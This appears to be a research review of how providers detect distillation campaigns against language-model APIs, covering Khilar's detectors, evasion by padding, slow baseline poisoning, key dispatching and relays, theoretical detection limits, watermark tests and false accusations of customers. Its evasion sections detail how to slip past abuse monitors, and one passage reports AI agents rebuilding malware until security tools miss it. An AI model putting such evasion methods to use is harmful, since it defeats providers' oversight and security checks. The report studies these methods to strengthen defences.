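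For campaign shares of 2.5% or less, no detector tested both kept false alarms near the target and caught most campaigns. Searching smaller batches of accounts doesn't help, because a campaign spread over many batches no longer forms a group in any of them. In 352 tests with one campaign account per batch, every detector failed. The tests on large populations may also have been too easy, because they mixed accounts from different weeks, which don't share the same homework deadlines and news.

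The honest traffic on a real API would also be different. WildChat's users mostly chat, whereas API customers run coding agents, nightly batch jobs and evaluation scripts that send templates from many accounts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found large spikes in WildChat's users and conversations after September 2024, many of them templated and typical of API use. Khilar's last test week ended on 1 September, before the log began to look like API traffic, and nobody appears to have published the same measurement on a provider's own records.

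### Expanding from known accounts

Seed expansion works with prompts as well as with timing. Khilar started with 15 of the 50 campaign accounts and added the 50 accounts most similar to them in the hollowed table. The resulting group contained 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts in populations of 2,500 to 10,000.

This works at sizes where hollowed selection fails because the campaign no longer has to be the strongest pattern in the table. The similarity between two unrelated accounts typically differs from zero by about 0.04 by chance, far below the 0.6 similarity between campaign accounts. Only accounts with the same interests as the known ones are likely to take campaign accounts' places on the list.

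Khilar made the test easier by setting the thresholds with hindsight and giving the method the campaign's size. Even so, only 35 campaign accounts were left to find, so at least 15 of the 50 added accounts were honest. A provider that expected the campaign to have 500 members would have added hundreds of honest customers.

As with timing, a shared payment card could supply the 15 known accounts. The two-scale test's alarms are a less certain source because they may flag as few as six accounts. An operator could also split the pattern by giving some accounts maths problems and others legal questions, and known maths accounts would then be little help in finding the legal ones.

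Khilar also simulated an active check, in which the provider slows down the named accounts in randomly chosen weeks and watches whether similar accounts become busier in those weeks. When the provider had named about half of a campaign's accounts, the check exposed every campaign that moved its blocked work to accounts the provider had not named. But a team of honest colleagues who shared a queue of work reacted the same way in 82% to 98% of runs. The check also takes 12 weeks and slows down any honest customers among the named accounts.

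### Replications and rival methods

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments independently. The only later study that builds on them, *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, is also by Khilar.

*FDINet* (2023) reported that there was not yet a countermeasure against model extraction spread over several clients, and Khilar notes that FDINet's own method tests pairs of clients for collusion. In Khilar's comparisons, the MMD test of Liu and colleagues was the strongest published alternative. FRAUDAR's search for dense groups, applied to a table of accounts and topics, caught at most 1% of campaigns. Other searches for small dense groups caught at most 4%, because they picked out honest accounts that used one topic unusually heavily.

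A provider could also simulate campaigns and train a classifier on the results. *Inference-Layer Security* (Lee, 2026) did this with artificial user sessions because no public set of labelled abuse existed. Providers have reason not to release one, because it would reveal how much abuse got through and show attackers which signals detectors use.

Lee's simulated abuse included distillation coordinated across many accounts, but the classifier scores each session separately, and Lee left the detection of whole campaigns for later work. The classifier's area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.993 against the simulator's true labels and 0.313 against the delayed and partly wrong labels that a real investigation team would have. A classifier that does well on its own simulator may also do much worse on real customers.

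Research on manipulated product data has also found it harder to identify the accounts in a campaign than to detect the campaign. *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (2026) first looks for distorted outcomes without using account identities, then attributes the distortion to accounts that take part repeatedly. In tests on two Amazon product categories, the distortion could still be detected when the accounts behind it could not be identified. The method relies on accounts reappearing, so a model provider would have trouble using it if operators replace banned accounts with new ones.

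*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) tries to make distillation less useful without detecting it. A language model chooses each word partly at random. The method correlates these random choices across accounts, but each account's answers still have the usual probabilities. An operator who pools answers from many accounts therefore collects less new information than the number of answers suggests. In the paper's experiments on images and text, this weakened distillation without affecting ordinary users' answers. The provider still has to decide which prompts are similar enough to share their randomness, and the paper leaves finer grouping of prompts and more capable adversaries to future work.

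## What happens when operators know the detectors?

The campaigns that Khilar's prompt detectors caught did little to hide beyond keeping each account at an ordinary volume. Operators who have read about a detector, or worked out from a wave of bans what it responds to, can also make their prompts look ordinary, grow slowly enough to become part of the baseline, spread their requests over keys differently, or replace banned accounts and move to other access routes. Khilar measured the effect of the first three in simulation. Most of the evidence on replacement accounts comes from Anthropic's reports.

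### Blending in with ordinary prompts

Padding means mixing ordinary prompts into a campaign's traffic. Khilar tried two forms, in which about half of every account's prompts came from real users. In the weeks he used to design his detectors, the two-scale test caught 85% of undisguised maths campaigns but only 21% to 24% of padded ones. In the 17 later weeks, it caught no padded campaigns.

Hollowed selection did much better because hollowing compares only the directions in which accounts differ from normal traffic. Padding makes each account differ less, but the campaign's accounts still differ in the same direction.

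| Padded campaigns caught | Two-scale test | Hollowed selection | Multi-outlier selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development weeks | 21% | 44–48% | 36–42% |
| Later weeks, 64–252 accounts | 0% | 50–57% | 0% |
| The same, with a second embedding model | 0% | 89% | 0% |
| Later weeks, all 260–469 active accounts | 0% | 96% | 0% |

Multi-outlier selection was the only version that still found undisguised campaigns among 10,000 accounts, but it rarely catches padded ones. It keeps the highest score from up to 20 candidate groups, so its threshold must exceed the highest score among many honest groups, and a padded campaign no longer scores that high. With thresholds taken from past traffic, it caught 3% to 10% of padded campaigns among 5,000 to 7,552 accounts. The good results for hollowed selection come from weeks with fewer than 500 accounts, where the campaign made up more than a tenth of the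 total. Khilar found no detector that reliably catches padded campaigns at the size of a real service.

An operator who knows the exact score can do more to evade detection. One simulated operator cut detection from 80% to 31% without any padding by choosing prompts that kept the two-scale score low. Another sent its most conspicuous prompts through a few accounts. The detector without hollowing raised an alarm 92% of the time, but it flagged only those few accounts, so a provider would have banned them and left nearly the whole campaign running. Hollowed selection still flagged about half of the remaining accounts.

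### What the disguise costs the distiller

Evading detection is of little use to a distiller if the student model learns little from the data collected. To measure this learning, Khilar trained a small model on the 3,000 question-and-answer pairs that each simulated campaign would have collected, then tested it on 400 GSM8K maths problems. He chose a student that had solved only 14 of the 400 before training.

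| Campaign | Gain in percentage points | Share of the undisguised gain | Caught by hollowed selection, later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems, undisguised | 10.4 | 100% | 100% |
| Half maths problems, half ordinary prompts | 7.6 | 73% | 50–96% |
| Maths problems rewritten to sound like chat users | 4.4 | 42% | Evaded every detector |
| Real users' prompts, with a raised share of maths | 2.2 | 21% | At most 4% |

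The student learned no maths from the ordinary prompts in the padded campaign, so it learned about as much as it would have from an undisguised campaign half the size.

The two campaigns that evaded every detector were short of suitable prompts, because only about 1.5% of real users' prompts were about maths. Khilar tried to make more by having a small language model rewrite maths problems in the style of chat users, but a classifier could tell the rewrites from real messages with an AUC of 0.97, and only 7.9% of them passed as real. A campaign that favoured the convincing rewrites escaped every detector, but it had only as much variety as 151 distinct prompts.

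The 42% figure is rough because it rests on one small student model, one test and two training runs, and a gain of 4.4 points is about 18 problems out of 400. The answers came from existing datasets, not from a live model. A stronger model would probably write more convincing disguises than the one Khilar used. Students that already had the skill learned as much from padded campaigns as from undisguised ones. A relay doesn't face the shortage, because its customers write ordinary prompts for it.

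A provider that already knows which accounts to watch leaves much less room to hide. If a share p of ordinary prompts concern the useful subject, and the campaign sends n prompts, the number of useful prompts it can add before an ideal test notices is about

√(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α)),

where α is the accepted chance of a false alarm. With p = 1.48%, α = 1% and 1,640 prompts a week for twelve weeks, ordinary users would send about 291 maths prompts, and the campaign could add only about 51. The hidden campaign built from real prompts sent about 1,500 maths prompts out of 3,000, where ordinary users would have sent 44. It escaped because the detectors didn't know which accounts belonged together. The formula is optimistic for the provider, since it treats every honest account as an average user and a real maths student is not one. Still, a payment card shared by a few dozen accounts could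 expose a campaign whose prompts look harmless when the detector has to search everyone.

### Growing into the baseline

A detector that compares each week with recent weeks can start to treat a campaign as normal. Khilar simulated campaigns that grew gradually during the weeks used to set the detectors' baseline and thresholds. Detection rates fell from 98% to 32% for hollowed selection, from 80% to 2% for the two-scale test, and from 89% to zero for multi-outlier selection.

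Much of the damage comes from the thresholds. Suppose a provider has scores from 300 past windows and sets its threshold so that 1% of them, or three windows, exceed it. If the growing campaign was present in ten of the 300 and produced the ten highest scores, the threshold falls among the campaign's own scores, and next week's traffic must exceed it to be flagged. A longer history helps only if the campaign is present in less than 1% of the windows.

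Operators also lose little by using this disguise. A campaign that grows steadily from nothing to full volume collects about half as much during the weeks of growth as it would have at full volume, and this loss occurs only once.

Freezing the baseline before a campaign begins recovers some of the detection lost to slow growth. In the development weeks, slow growth cut the two-scale test's detection rate from 95% to 12%, and a frozen baseline raised it to 44%. The false-alarm rate rose to 5.2%, because legitimate traffic had also changed. Khilar tried tracking the gap between scores against the frozen and the updated baseline, which should widen as a campaign grows, but this caught only 3% of the growing campaigns. He calls slow poisoning the most serious threat he found.

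### Spreading requests over keys differently

*Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* includes a test against an operator who knows every timing detector. Khilar gave the simulated operator a pool of 40 keys and let it choose its dispatcher, then added its traffic to an hour of real requests from 3,069 accounts on Chutes. He counted a pool as hidden only if the classifier labelled it "none", no statistic was more than three standard deviations out in the suspicious direction, and seed expansion ranked its keys with an AUC below 0.7.

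The table gives the throughput of four dispatchers compared with a plain round-robin counter that has the same quota and number of workers.

| How the operator uses its keys | 8 workers, 15 requests a minute per key | 8 workers, 3 a minute | 40 workers, 3 a minute | Hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-robin counter | 100% | 100% | 100% | No |
| Counter with long random waits | 49% | 51% | 65% | No |
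| One worker per key | 98% | 61% | 83% | Yes |
| One worker per key, paced like a person | 11% | 12% | 15% | Yes |

Every counter that rotated keys left a visible ring, regardless of quota or wait length. A worker that stays on its own key looks like an honest batch job, so the timing tests can't detect it. In a second hour of Chutes traffic, the pool with one worker per key kept 106%, 55% and 87% of the counter's throughput. Using one worker per key, the best way of hiding, therefore reduced throughput little or not at all under the loose quota, but by 39% to 45% when the quota was tight and there were few workers.

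The loss comes from the unused keys. Eight workers with one key each can send at most 24 requests a minute under the tight quota. If they rotate through all 40 keys, the quota allows 120 a minute, so only response time limits them.

Random waits don't hide a counter, but they weaken the other timing tests. Short waits cut the AUC of seed expansion for a counter from at least 0.91 to 0.69. In the live tests, waits that reduced each worker's throughput by about a quarter also erased the echo of the provider's secret delays. An operator who adds waits to escape those two tests still can't avoid the ring unless it stops rotating.

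### The trade-off between content and timing

One worker per key has a drawback for the distiller. If it runs few workers, it uses few keys, and each key carries a large share of the prompts. Suppose a monitor watches the content of each key, and every distillation prompt adds a little evidence ε. After v prompts the evidence stands at about ε√v standard deviations. If the alarm goes off at z, a campaign of n prompts needs at least

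M = n × ε² / z²

keys to stay below it. With ε = 0.1 and z = 5, a key can carry 2,500 prompts, and a campaign of a million prompts needs 400 keys.

An operator with eight workers must then move a worker to a new key at least 392 times. In a closed loop, each move leaves a hand-off between two keys in the log. An operator with 400 workers, each on its own key, needs no moves and escapes both monitors.

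Khilar describes the trade-off as real but narrow. A worker is a thread in a program, so running 400 takes little more computing power than running eight. A single hand-off is also weak evidence, and an operator who uses each key once and discards it leaves few hand-offs to detect. The trade-off matters only when running many accounts at once is difficult or expensive, for example because each needs its own network address or because all of an organisation's accounts share a limit on simultaneous requests. A separate limit for each account wouldn't help, because a worker with its own key needs only one request at a time.

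### Replacing accounts and changing routes

An operator can also accept losing accounts. The relay networks in Anthropic's February report replace each banned account and use several access routes at once. The joint US advisory, as Khilar summarises it, describes automated failover to other access routes.

Khilar's student model suggests why this can work better than hiding. His detectors typically caught an undisguised maths campaign of 1,640 prompts a week in its first week. By then the operator had enough examples for a gain of about 8.8 points, twice what the best hidden campaign gained from 3,000 prompts. Even a weekly test that caught every campaign would have let most of that gain through.

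The speed of the ban therefore matters as much as the detection rate. According to *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Anthropic said in October that its classifiers often ban a distillation account within two hours of the account starting a campaign. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, about 850 exchanges per account per day, an account would send about 70 exchanges in that time. Collecting Alibaba's 151 million exchanges at that rate would take over two million accounts. The operator could send requests faster from each account, but would then hit quotas and trigger volume alarms.

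Anthropic's cases include some signs that operators adapt, but none clearly shows an operator reacting to a detector. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which shows how quickly an operator can redirect a campaign, but MiniMax was responding to the release. Anthropic also reported that Moonshot later changed its approach to concentrate on reconstructing Claude's reasoning. The February report mentions hundreds of Moonshot accounts, and the September report mentions 5,380. Moonshot may have spread its traffic across more accounts after bans, or Anthropic may simply have found more of the accounts.

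The clearest example of automated adaptation comes from malware. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its tools, then rebuilt the recognised ones until they went undetected. A distiller could use agents in a similar way to learn from bans, but this feedback would be slower and less clear, since the distiller couldn't tell from a ban whether a prompt, a payment card or the timing caused it. Anthropic doesn't report that any distiller has done this.

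### Publishing the methods or keeping them secret

Anthropic and CrowdStrike publish results and cases but withhold many details of their detectors. The case for secrecy is that an operator can't easily tune its traffic to a score it doesn't know, and has to risk losing accounts to learn what triggers a ban.

Khilar published his detectors, his code and the ways he found to defeat them. He argues that a defender can't evaluate a monitor without knowing how it fails, and that his evasion methods follow from the monitor's design or from long-known ideas. He adds that attackers already go further by relaying real customers' requests. He also says that the behaviours that escape his timing tests are already defaults in common tools, so publishing how much they weaken detection mainly tells providers which signals remain useful. Outsiders also need published error rates to judge whether a provider's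 accusations and bans are sound.

In Khilar's experiments, padding and slow growth did more damage to the two-scale test than choosing prompts against its score, though only the last required knowing the score. Anyone can guess that padding with ordinary prompts makes traffic look ordinary, and growing slowly requires only the guess that the provider compares traffic with the recent past. A provider still gains something by hiding its exact features and thresholds, but it would be unwise to rely on a detector that fails once operators know what kind it is. Publishing the type of detector, its false-alarm rate and its measured weaknesses reveals much less than publishing the score.

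### Defences that survive disclosure

Secret random choices are useful because an operator who knows the method still doesn't know the choices. They guarantee the false-alarm rate of the delayed-answer test even when ordinary traffic changes, but they don't guarantee detection, as the random waits show.

For the baseline, Khilar recommends keeping frozen copies of the reference traffic and past scores beside the updated ones, and checking how the thresholds drift. His results show that this check is not yet a reliable alarm, but a steadily rising threshold is still a reason to investigate which accounts are raising it. A baseline drawn only from verified customers would be harder to poison, but it would make honest newcomers look unusual.

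Combining signals helps most when no single disguise defeats them all. A padded campaign that rotates its keys through a counter may escape a content test but still leave a ring of keys used in turn. If it gives every worker its own key, the ring disappears, but a payment card may still connect the accounts. However, the timing search for unknown rings failed on lightly loaded pools in real traffic, and an operator with ordinary-looking prompts, separate payment details and one worker per key escapes the content, timing and payment checks. Evidence can also be added up over several weeks, so a disguise that halves the weekly signal delays detection instead of preventing it. Khilar did not run such a sequential test with hollowed selection, the detector best suited to padded campaigns.

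Quotas make hiding harder only if they are low enough to limit operators' traffic. Even at its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent about 850 exchanges per account per day, or 0.6 a minute, far below the three a minute that counted as a tight quota in Khilar's simulation. A quota low enough to constrain such a campaign would also stop honest developers whose coding assistants send several hundred requests a day. A provider could keep quotas low for new and unverified accounts and raise them as customers build a payment history, but this would push operators towards buying or stealing established accounts. In a related step, Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that operators most often used to open fraudulent accounts.

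## What can behaviour not show, however good the detector?

Some campaigns leave records that honest customers could just as easily have produced. No detector that relies on those records can reliably tell the campaigns from honest customers, and Khilar works out how poorly even the best possible detector must perform.

### When an honest group looks the same

His argument has three premises:

1. In a share π of the weeks without a campaign, a group of honest accounts appears whose prompts follow the same probabilities as the campaign's.
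2. That group's activity is unrelated to the rest of the week's traffic.
3. The detector raises an alarm in at most a share α of the weeks without a campaign.

If all three hold, the detector catches the campaign in at most α/π of its weeks.

Suppose α is 1% and π is 20%, and take 1,000 weeks without a campaign. The detector is allowed ten alarms. In 200 of the weeks, a class of students works through the same kind of maths problems as the campaign would send. Even if all ten alarms fall in those 200 weeks, the detector fires in only 5% of them. A week with the campaign looks exactly like a week with the class, so the detector fires in at most 5% of campaign weeks too. To catch half of the campaign weeks, the provider would have to accept false alarms in 10% of honest weeks, or about five a year.

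Lookalikes protect a campaign much less when they are rare. If π is 5%, the ceiling rises to 20%, and if π is 1% or lower, it reaches 100% and no longer limits the detector.

An exact match is probably uncommon when a campaign writes its own prompts, but a close match raises the ceiling only a little. Let δ be the largest difference between the campaign's and the honest group's probabilities of producing any outcome the provider could observe. The ceiling is then α/π + δ, so a δ of 10 percentage points would raise it from 5% to 15%.

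A campaign is indistinguishable from an honest group only if that group's activity is also unrelated to everything else in the log. School classes, for example, send requests in term time, when other students are asking for help too. If a campaign sends homework problems in August, when no classes are running, a provider may notice by comparing the traffic with earlier Augusts.

The ceiling depends on which signals the detector uses. Suppose groups with the campaign's prompts appear in 20% of weeks, but groups that also share payment details as the campaign does appear in only 2%. Using both signals raises the ceiling from 5% to 50%. It may not be possible to build a detector that reaches 50%, but the higher ceiling shows why a second kind of evidence can help more than better analysis of the first. The ceiling also restates the benign-coordination barrier so that it covers every possible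 test, not just those that score groups.

### Relays

A relay that forwards real customers' requests may meet the premises almost perfectly. Ordinary customers appear every week, so π is close to 1 and the ceiling falls to about α. The detector then does no better than flagging weeks at random.

This depends on the relay's accounts looking like ordinary accounts, which Khilar assumes. A relay that mixes many customers' conversations in one account may produce a log that changes subject more often than one person's would. A relay that passes on only its customers' most valuable questions may send an unusual amount of code or maths.

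He did not simulate a relay, which he calls the most important open experiment. His campaigns of random real prompts hint at the result. The detectors caught almost none of them, yet hollowed selection ranked weeks with such a campaign above ordinary weeks with an AUC of 0.88. He attributes part of this score to building the accounts from prompts pooled across many users instead of copying whole users. A relay that scatters its customers' requests over its accounts also mixes users, so it may leave a weak trace, but an honest company whose app serves thousands of people through a few keys could leave the same one.

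### Workers that keep one key

In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar makes the same argument about timing. Suppose an operator runs 40 independent workers, each using only its own key. Their timestamps follow the same probability distribution as those of 40 companies that each run one batch job. Any test that flags such a group of companies at most 1% of the time therefore flags the operator at most 1% of the time. The same holds for a relay whose requests arrive at random moments on randomly chosen keys.

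The live test results were consistent with the proof. When each worker kept its own key, the occupancy ratio stayed close to 1, site-wide searches did not find the pool, and delaying an answer on one key had no effect on the other keys. Delaying answers did affect later requests on the same key, by 30 to 44 standard deviations. This shows that a program is waiting for each answer before it sends the next request, as an honest batch job also does.

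The proof requires the workers to be independent and the honest population to contain similar clients. A relay with bursty traffic did not meet the first condition because all its keys became busy and quiet together, and the occupancy test flagged it at 157 standard deviations. The proof covers only timestamps, so identical prompts or a shared payment card could still expose the pool.

### What a small difference is worth

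A difference that is too small to act on in one week may be enough after several. As in the earlier discussion of campaigns below the barrier, the best possible test needs about

ln(1/α) / D weeks

on average. D is the relative entropy between weeks with a campaign and weeks without one. To compute it, take the probability of each weekly result with the campaign, divide by its probability without the campaign, take the logarithm, and average over campaign weeks.

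In the earlier example, the class of students appears in 20% of honest weeks, while the campaign appears every week. If the provider records only whether such a group is present, D is ln(1/0.2) = 1.61, and the formula gives 4.61 / 1.61, or about three weeks. This matches the direct calculation, in which an honest group appears three weeks in a row with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. So the 5% ceiling on a single week doesn't hold over a longer period, provided that honest groups come and go independently from week to week. But a real class lasts a whole term, so seeing a group three weeks in a row would be very weak evidence of a campaign.

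For a detector that raises an alarm in 1% of honest weeks, the formula gives these waiting times:

| Share of campaign weeks with an alarm | D | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.61 | 3 weeks |
| 20% | 0.43 | 11 weeks |
| 5% | 0.041 | 2 years |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 23 years |

A test that used the weekly scores, not just whether each one crossed the threshold, could be faster. But the formula assumes that the campaign is steady, that the weeks are independent, and that the provider knows how likely every result is with and without a campaign.

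A provider that doesn't know what a campaign looks like can only compare each week with past ones. Khilar's sequential test does this with about 320 past windows, and it took three weeks to flag obvious campaigns. Even when a campaign outscores all 320, one week multiplies the evidence by only about 9.4 and two weeks by 89, just short of the factor of 100 the test needs.

Padded campaigns took much longer to detect. With the two-scale score, the sequential test typically needed 15 weeks in the development data, and in most runs on the later data it raised no alarm within 16 weeks. An operator with 15 weeks of padded traffic would have collected enough for a gain of 15.5 percentage points on the school maths test, compared with 12.7 points for an undisguised campaign caught in week three. Anthropic's counts for DeepSeek, Zhipu and Xiaomi each cover only 14 to 20 days. If the campaigns were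 that short, a 15-week test would finish long after they ended.

### How many useful prompts can hide

The same mathematics limits how much an operator can collect unnoticed. Suppose a share p of ordinary prompts concern a useful subject, and a campaign raises this share to c. For small increases, each prompt adds about

(c − p)² / (2p(1 − p))

of evidence on average. If the campaign sends n prompts, m of which are useful prompts beyond the number that ordinary users would send, then c − p = m/n. The total evidence is m² / (2p(1 − p)n). An ideal test needs ln(1/α), so the largest m that stays below it is

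m = √(2p(1 − p) × n × ln(1/α)).

By this formula, which appeared earlier, a campaign in Khilar's worked case (p = 1.48%, α = 1%, 1,640 prompts a week for twelve weeks) could hide about 51 maths prompts on top of the 291 that ordinary users would send. Because the number it can hide grows with the square root of the total number of prompts, a campaign 100 times larger could hide only ten times as many extra prompts, about 514 among nearly two million.

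Even the smaller campaign's total of 342 can be enough for a student model that already has the skill. The limit is a real obstacle only when the student has to learn the skill from scratch.

Besides independent prompts, the formula assumes that the provider knows which accounts to watch and that every honest account is an average user. Khilar therefore derives a separate limit for a provider that can see which accounts concentrate on the subject but not which of them are working together. If a share q of A honest accounts are of this kind, the number of campaign accounts that can hide among them for w weeks is about

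√(2Aq × ln(1/α) / (w(1 − q))).

In his log, q was 0.25%. For 100,000 accounts over twelve weeks, the formula gives about 14 accounts that could hide. If each sent 33 prompts a week and every prompt was useful, they would collect about 5,500 useful prompts, 16 times as many as the campaign that imitates the average user. On a service where 5% of accounts ask mainly about maths, about 64 could hide. How hard it is to hide therefore depends on the provider's customers as well as on the operator's skill.

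### The same behaviour, different purposes

A campaign may not be what the provider suspects, even if it is easy to detect. Shared timing shows that keys share a dispatcher, and similar prompts show that accounts cover the same subject, but neither shows that somebody has sold a key or is training a model on the answers.

The timing experiments included an honest company that spread its work over ten of its own keys, and a campaign that used the same kind of dispatcher. Their occupancy ratios were 0.097 and 0.096 on the lightly loaded server, and 0.035 and 0.033 on the overloaded one. The classifier correctly labelled both as using a shuffle in every run.

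The prompt detectors can also mistake evaluation for distillation. Khilar simulated honest teams that ran the standard school maths test from three or ten accounts. These teams set off the two-scale test in 79% to 80% of development weeks, about as often as distillation did. In the later weeks, hollowed selection flagged the ten-account teams every time and the three-account teams 34% of the time.

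Sometimes different uses of an API leave identical logs. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek relayed customer exchanges to Claude and kept some of them for training. If they had deleted every exchange, Anthropic would have received the same requests at the same times.

### Test purchases

A provider can get more direct evidence of resale by buying access from a relay, sending a prompt that contains a random string, and searching its own log for that string. The account that delivered the prompt carries traffic for the relay. False matches should be extremely rare, because an honest customer has no reason to send the same string.

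Each test prompt the provider buys through a relay reveals only the account that handled it. If the relay picks at random among 300 accounts, the provider needs about 208 prompts to see half of them and about 690 to see 90%. Seed expansion could then start from those accounts.

A match doesn't show who sold the access. The key may have been stolen from the account's owner, or the relay may be buying from another relay. Failing to find the string proves little, because Wu and colleagues' purchases suggest that some relays may answer with a different model. A test purchase also can't show whether the relay keeps its customers' conversations for training.

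### Testing a released model

Evidence of training has to come from the model that was trained. For example, a provider can use a secret key to hide a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in its model's answers. In the schemes that companies have deployed, each word keeps its usual probability, so readers without the key notice nothing. A student model trained on enough watermarked answers can pick up traces of the pattern.

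Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026), in *Watermark Basins*, test for these traces using only the suspect model's answers:

1. The provider generates answers with its real watermark key and with 999 decoy keys that it has never used in public.
2. It asks the suspect model about 1,900 questions on the subject under investigation.
3. For each set of answers, it calculates how a small neutral model would have to change to make those answers more likely.
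4. It removes the changes that answers from 43 unrelated models also produce.
5. It compares what remains for the suspect with what remains for each key, and ranks the keys by similarity.

If the suspect never trained on the provider's watermarked text, the real key is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 keys, so it would come first by chance only 0.1% of the time.

For each version of the watermark, the team trained 1,200 student models on watermarked maths answers. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the test detected 79% of them when the watermark depended on one preceding token and 45% when it depended on three. An older test detected 29% and 1.3% respectively.

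The student models were trained almost entirely on watermarked answers, but a large laboratory's model would not be. When at most 10% of the training answers carried the watermark, detection was no better than chance. Detection also depends on the provider testing the right subject. With the three-token watermark and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test caught 83% of student models using maths questions, 4% using code questions and 1% using general chat. Further training on clean examples cut detection to between 1% and 4%, but further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, left it at 93% or higher.

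Chang and colleagues report that Anthropic watermarks text from Claude models released since August 2026. The campaigns Anthropic has counted had collected their answers by July, so a watermark test could not confirm them. A positive result also wouldn't show how a laboratory obtained the text, because users publish their conversations with chatbots. A provider could give a suspected group of accounts its own watermark key, and a match would connect the model to those accounts. Chang and colleagues did not try this, and their 10% result suggests that it would work only if the group had supplied much of the training data.

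The other approach needs no watermark, but it does need an earlier version of the suspect model. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, collect answers from several possible teachers and measure how surprising each answer is to the earlier and the later version. The score for a teacher is

average surprise of the earlier version − average surprise of the later version.

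A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives it. Suppose Claude's answers have an average surprise of 1.20 under the earlier version and 0.90 under the later one, while Gemini's fall from 1.10 to 1.05. Each score is the drop in average surprise, which is 0.30 for Claude and 0.05 for Gemini, so by this test Claude is the more likely teacher.

The method named the right teacher for all 19 models that the team distilled and for all seven public models whose teacher was known to be DeepSeek-R1. In those tests, the true teacher was always among the candidates. It was harder to decide whether any of the candidates was a model's teacher. Accuracy was 83% for new students of teachers used in calibration and 60.5% for students of other teachers, where guessing would give about 50%.

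The test needs the suspect model's token probabilities, which are easy to get when a laboratory publishes the model's weights but often impossible to get when it sells only access. It also needs the teacher's full reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, accuracy on the seven public models fell to zero. OpenAI or Anthropic could run the test with their own models' hidden reasoning, but an outside investigator could not.

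The team assumes a single teacher and does not say which model the test would identify if one model wrote the training data and another rewrote it. This question applies to Zhipu's reported campaign, which used Claude mainly to clean data that Zhipu had already collected.

When Rawat and colleagues applied the method to DeepSeek-R1 itself, OpenAI's o1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidate models. One member of the team works at OpenAI, which has investigated DeepSeek for distillation. The team calls the result preliminary because the candidate models may have learnt from one another and R1 could have acquired o1's behaviour through a third model.

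## How many honest customers are flagged, and how well do deployed systems work?

Suppose 500 of a provider's million accounts are abusive. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest accounts flags 450 abusive accounts and about 1,000 honest ones. Its precision is 31%, so about two of every three flagged accounts are honest.

The provider can raise precision by searching groups of accounts where abuse is more common. If 200 of the 20,000 newest accounts with prepaid cards are abusive, the same detector flags 180 of them and about 20 honest accounts, for a precision of 90%. The customers at risk of being wrongly flagged are then honest newcomers who may have no other way to pay.

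Detectors that look for groups have a different problem, because the honest groups they flag often do have a single operator. Let c be the number of campaigns in the traffic and b the number of honest organisations that run several accounts in the same way. If the detector flags both equally often,

precision = c / (c + b).

If there are ten honest setups for every campaign and a detector flags both at the same rate, its precision is 1/11, or 9%. Making the detector more sensitive doesn't improve precision, since it flags more of both. Nobody has published the real ratio of honest setups to campaigns for a large provider. In three hours of traffic on Chutes, Khilar's timing methods found two relays that he had not planted, but he had no evidence that either was abusive.

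### Honest customers most at risk

The timing classifier in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* gave the same label to an extraction campaign and to an honest company that spread one queue of work over several accounts. Teams that run benchmarks can also be flagged. In simulation, they set off Khilar's prompt monitor in 79% to 80% of weeks.

In November 2026, a Hacker News user asked how a company can prove that it does not distil Anthropic's models. According to the post, Anthropic had accused the user's company of collecting Claude's answers to train its own model and had given it 24 hours to show otherwise. The user said the company trained no models and suspected that its automated benchmarks, which run whenever it changes its AI settings, had led to the accusation.

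The account is anonymous and unconfirmed. KIberblick's *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (2026), an article on a German site for IT professionals, notes that the poster neither published Anthropic's message nor replied in the thread, and that Anthropic had not commented by 26 November. Still, the explanation is plausible. A regression test, which repeats fixed questions to check that an application still answers correctly, doesn't break Anthropic's terms, but it sends many similar requests automatically and stores the answers, as a distiller would. The accused company could show its test code, but it could hardly prove that nobody had trained on the stored answers.

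Several people who replied to the post suspected a leaked key. KIberblick points out that, according to Anthropic's September report, stolen keys most often come from legitimate customers who accidentally exposed them, for example in public code or an app. In such a case the provider would correctly identify the traffic as distillation but wrongly attribute it to the customer. Anthropic's commercial terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts, which may include distillation by someone who stole their key.

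Researchers who train models also risk being flagged. *Anthropic начала массово блокировать платящих пользователей при попытках обучения или дообучения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports a complaint by Shao, a doctoral student at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. He says he used an open model to generate training examples and Claude only to submit jobs and analyse the results. He reports that Anthropic then moved him from Opus 5.5 to the older Opus 5, ended his sessions and blocked workflows that involved fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). The article relies only on his account, and Anthropic had not commented.

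Even if Shao's account is accurate, it isn't clear that Anthropic made a mistake. Its commercial terms forbid customers from using the service to train competing models, a ban that may cover more than training on Claude's answers. Reducing false alarms would not settle whether a student's research model competes with Claude, because that is a question about the contract.

### Anthropic's October 2026 figures

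Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) contains the most detailed claims about a deployed system, though the company calls its evidence early. The table shows what the four main figures cover.

| Claim | What the figure covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Distillers harvest 90–99% less data | Reasoning text extracted on Anthropic's own platform | Ordinary answers, and traffic that moved elsewhere |
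| False positives below 0.1% | Legitimate requests that the filters block, according to press accounts | How many honest customers lose access |
| Bans within two hours | Time from the start of an account's campaign to its ban | Accounts that Anthropic never caught |
| Tens of thousands of accounts banned | Accounts that Anthropic links to distillation | How many of the bans were mistakes |

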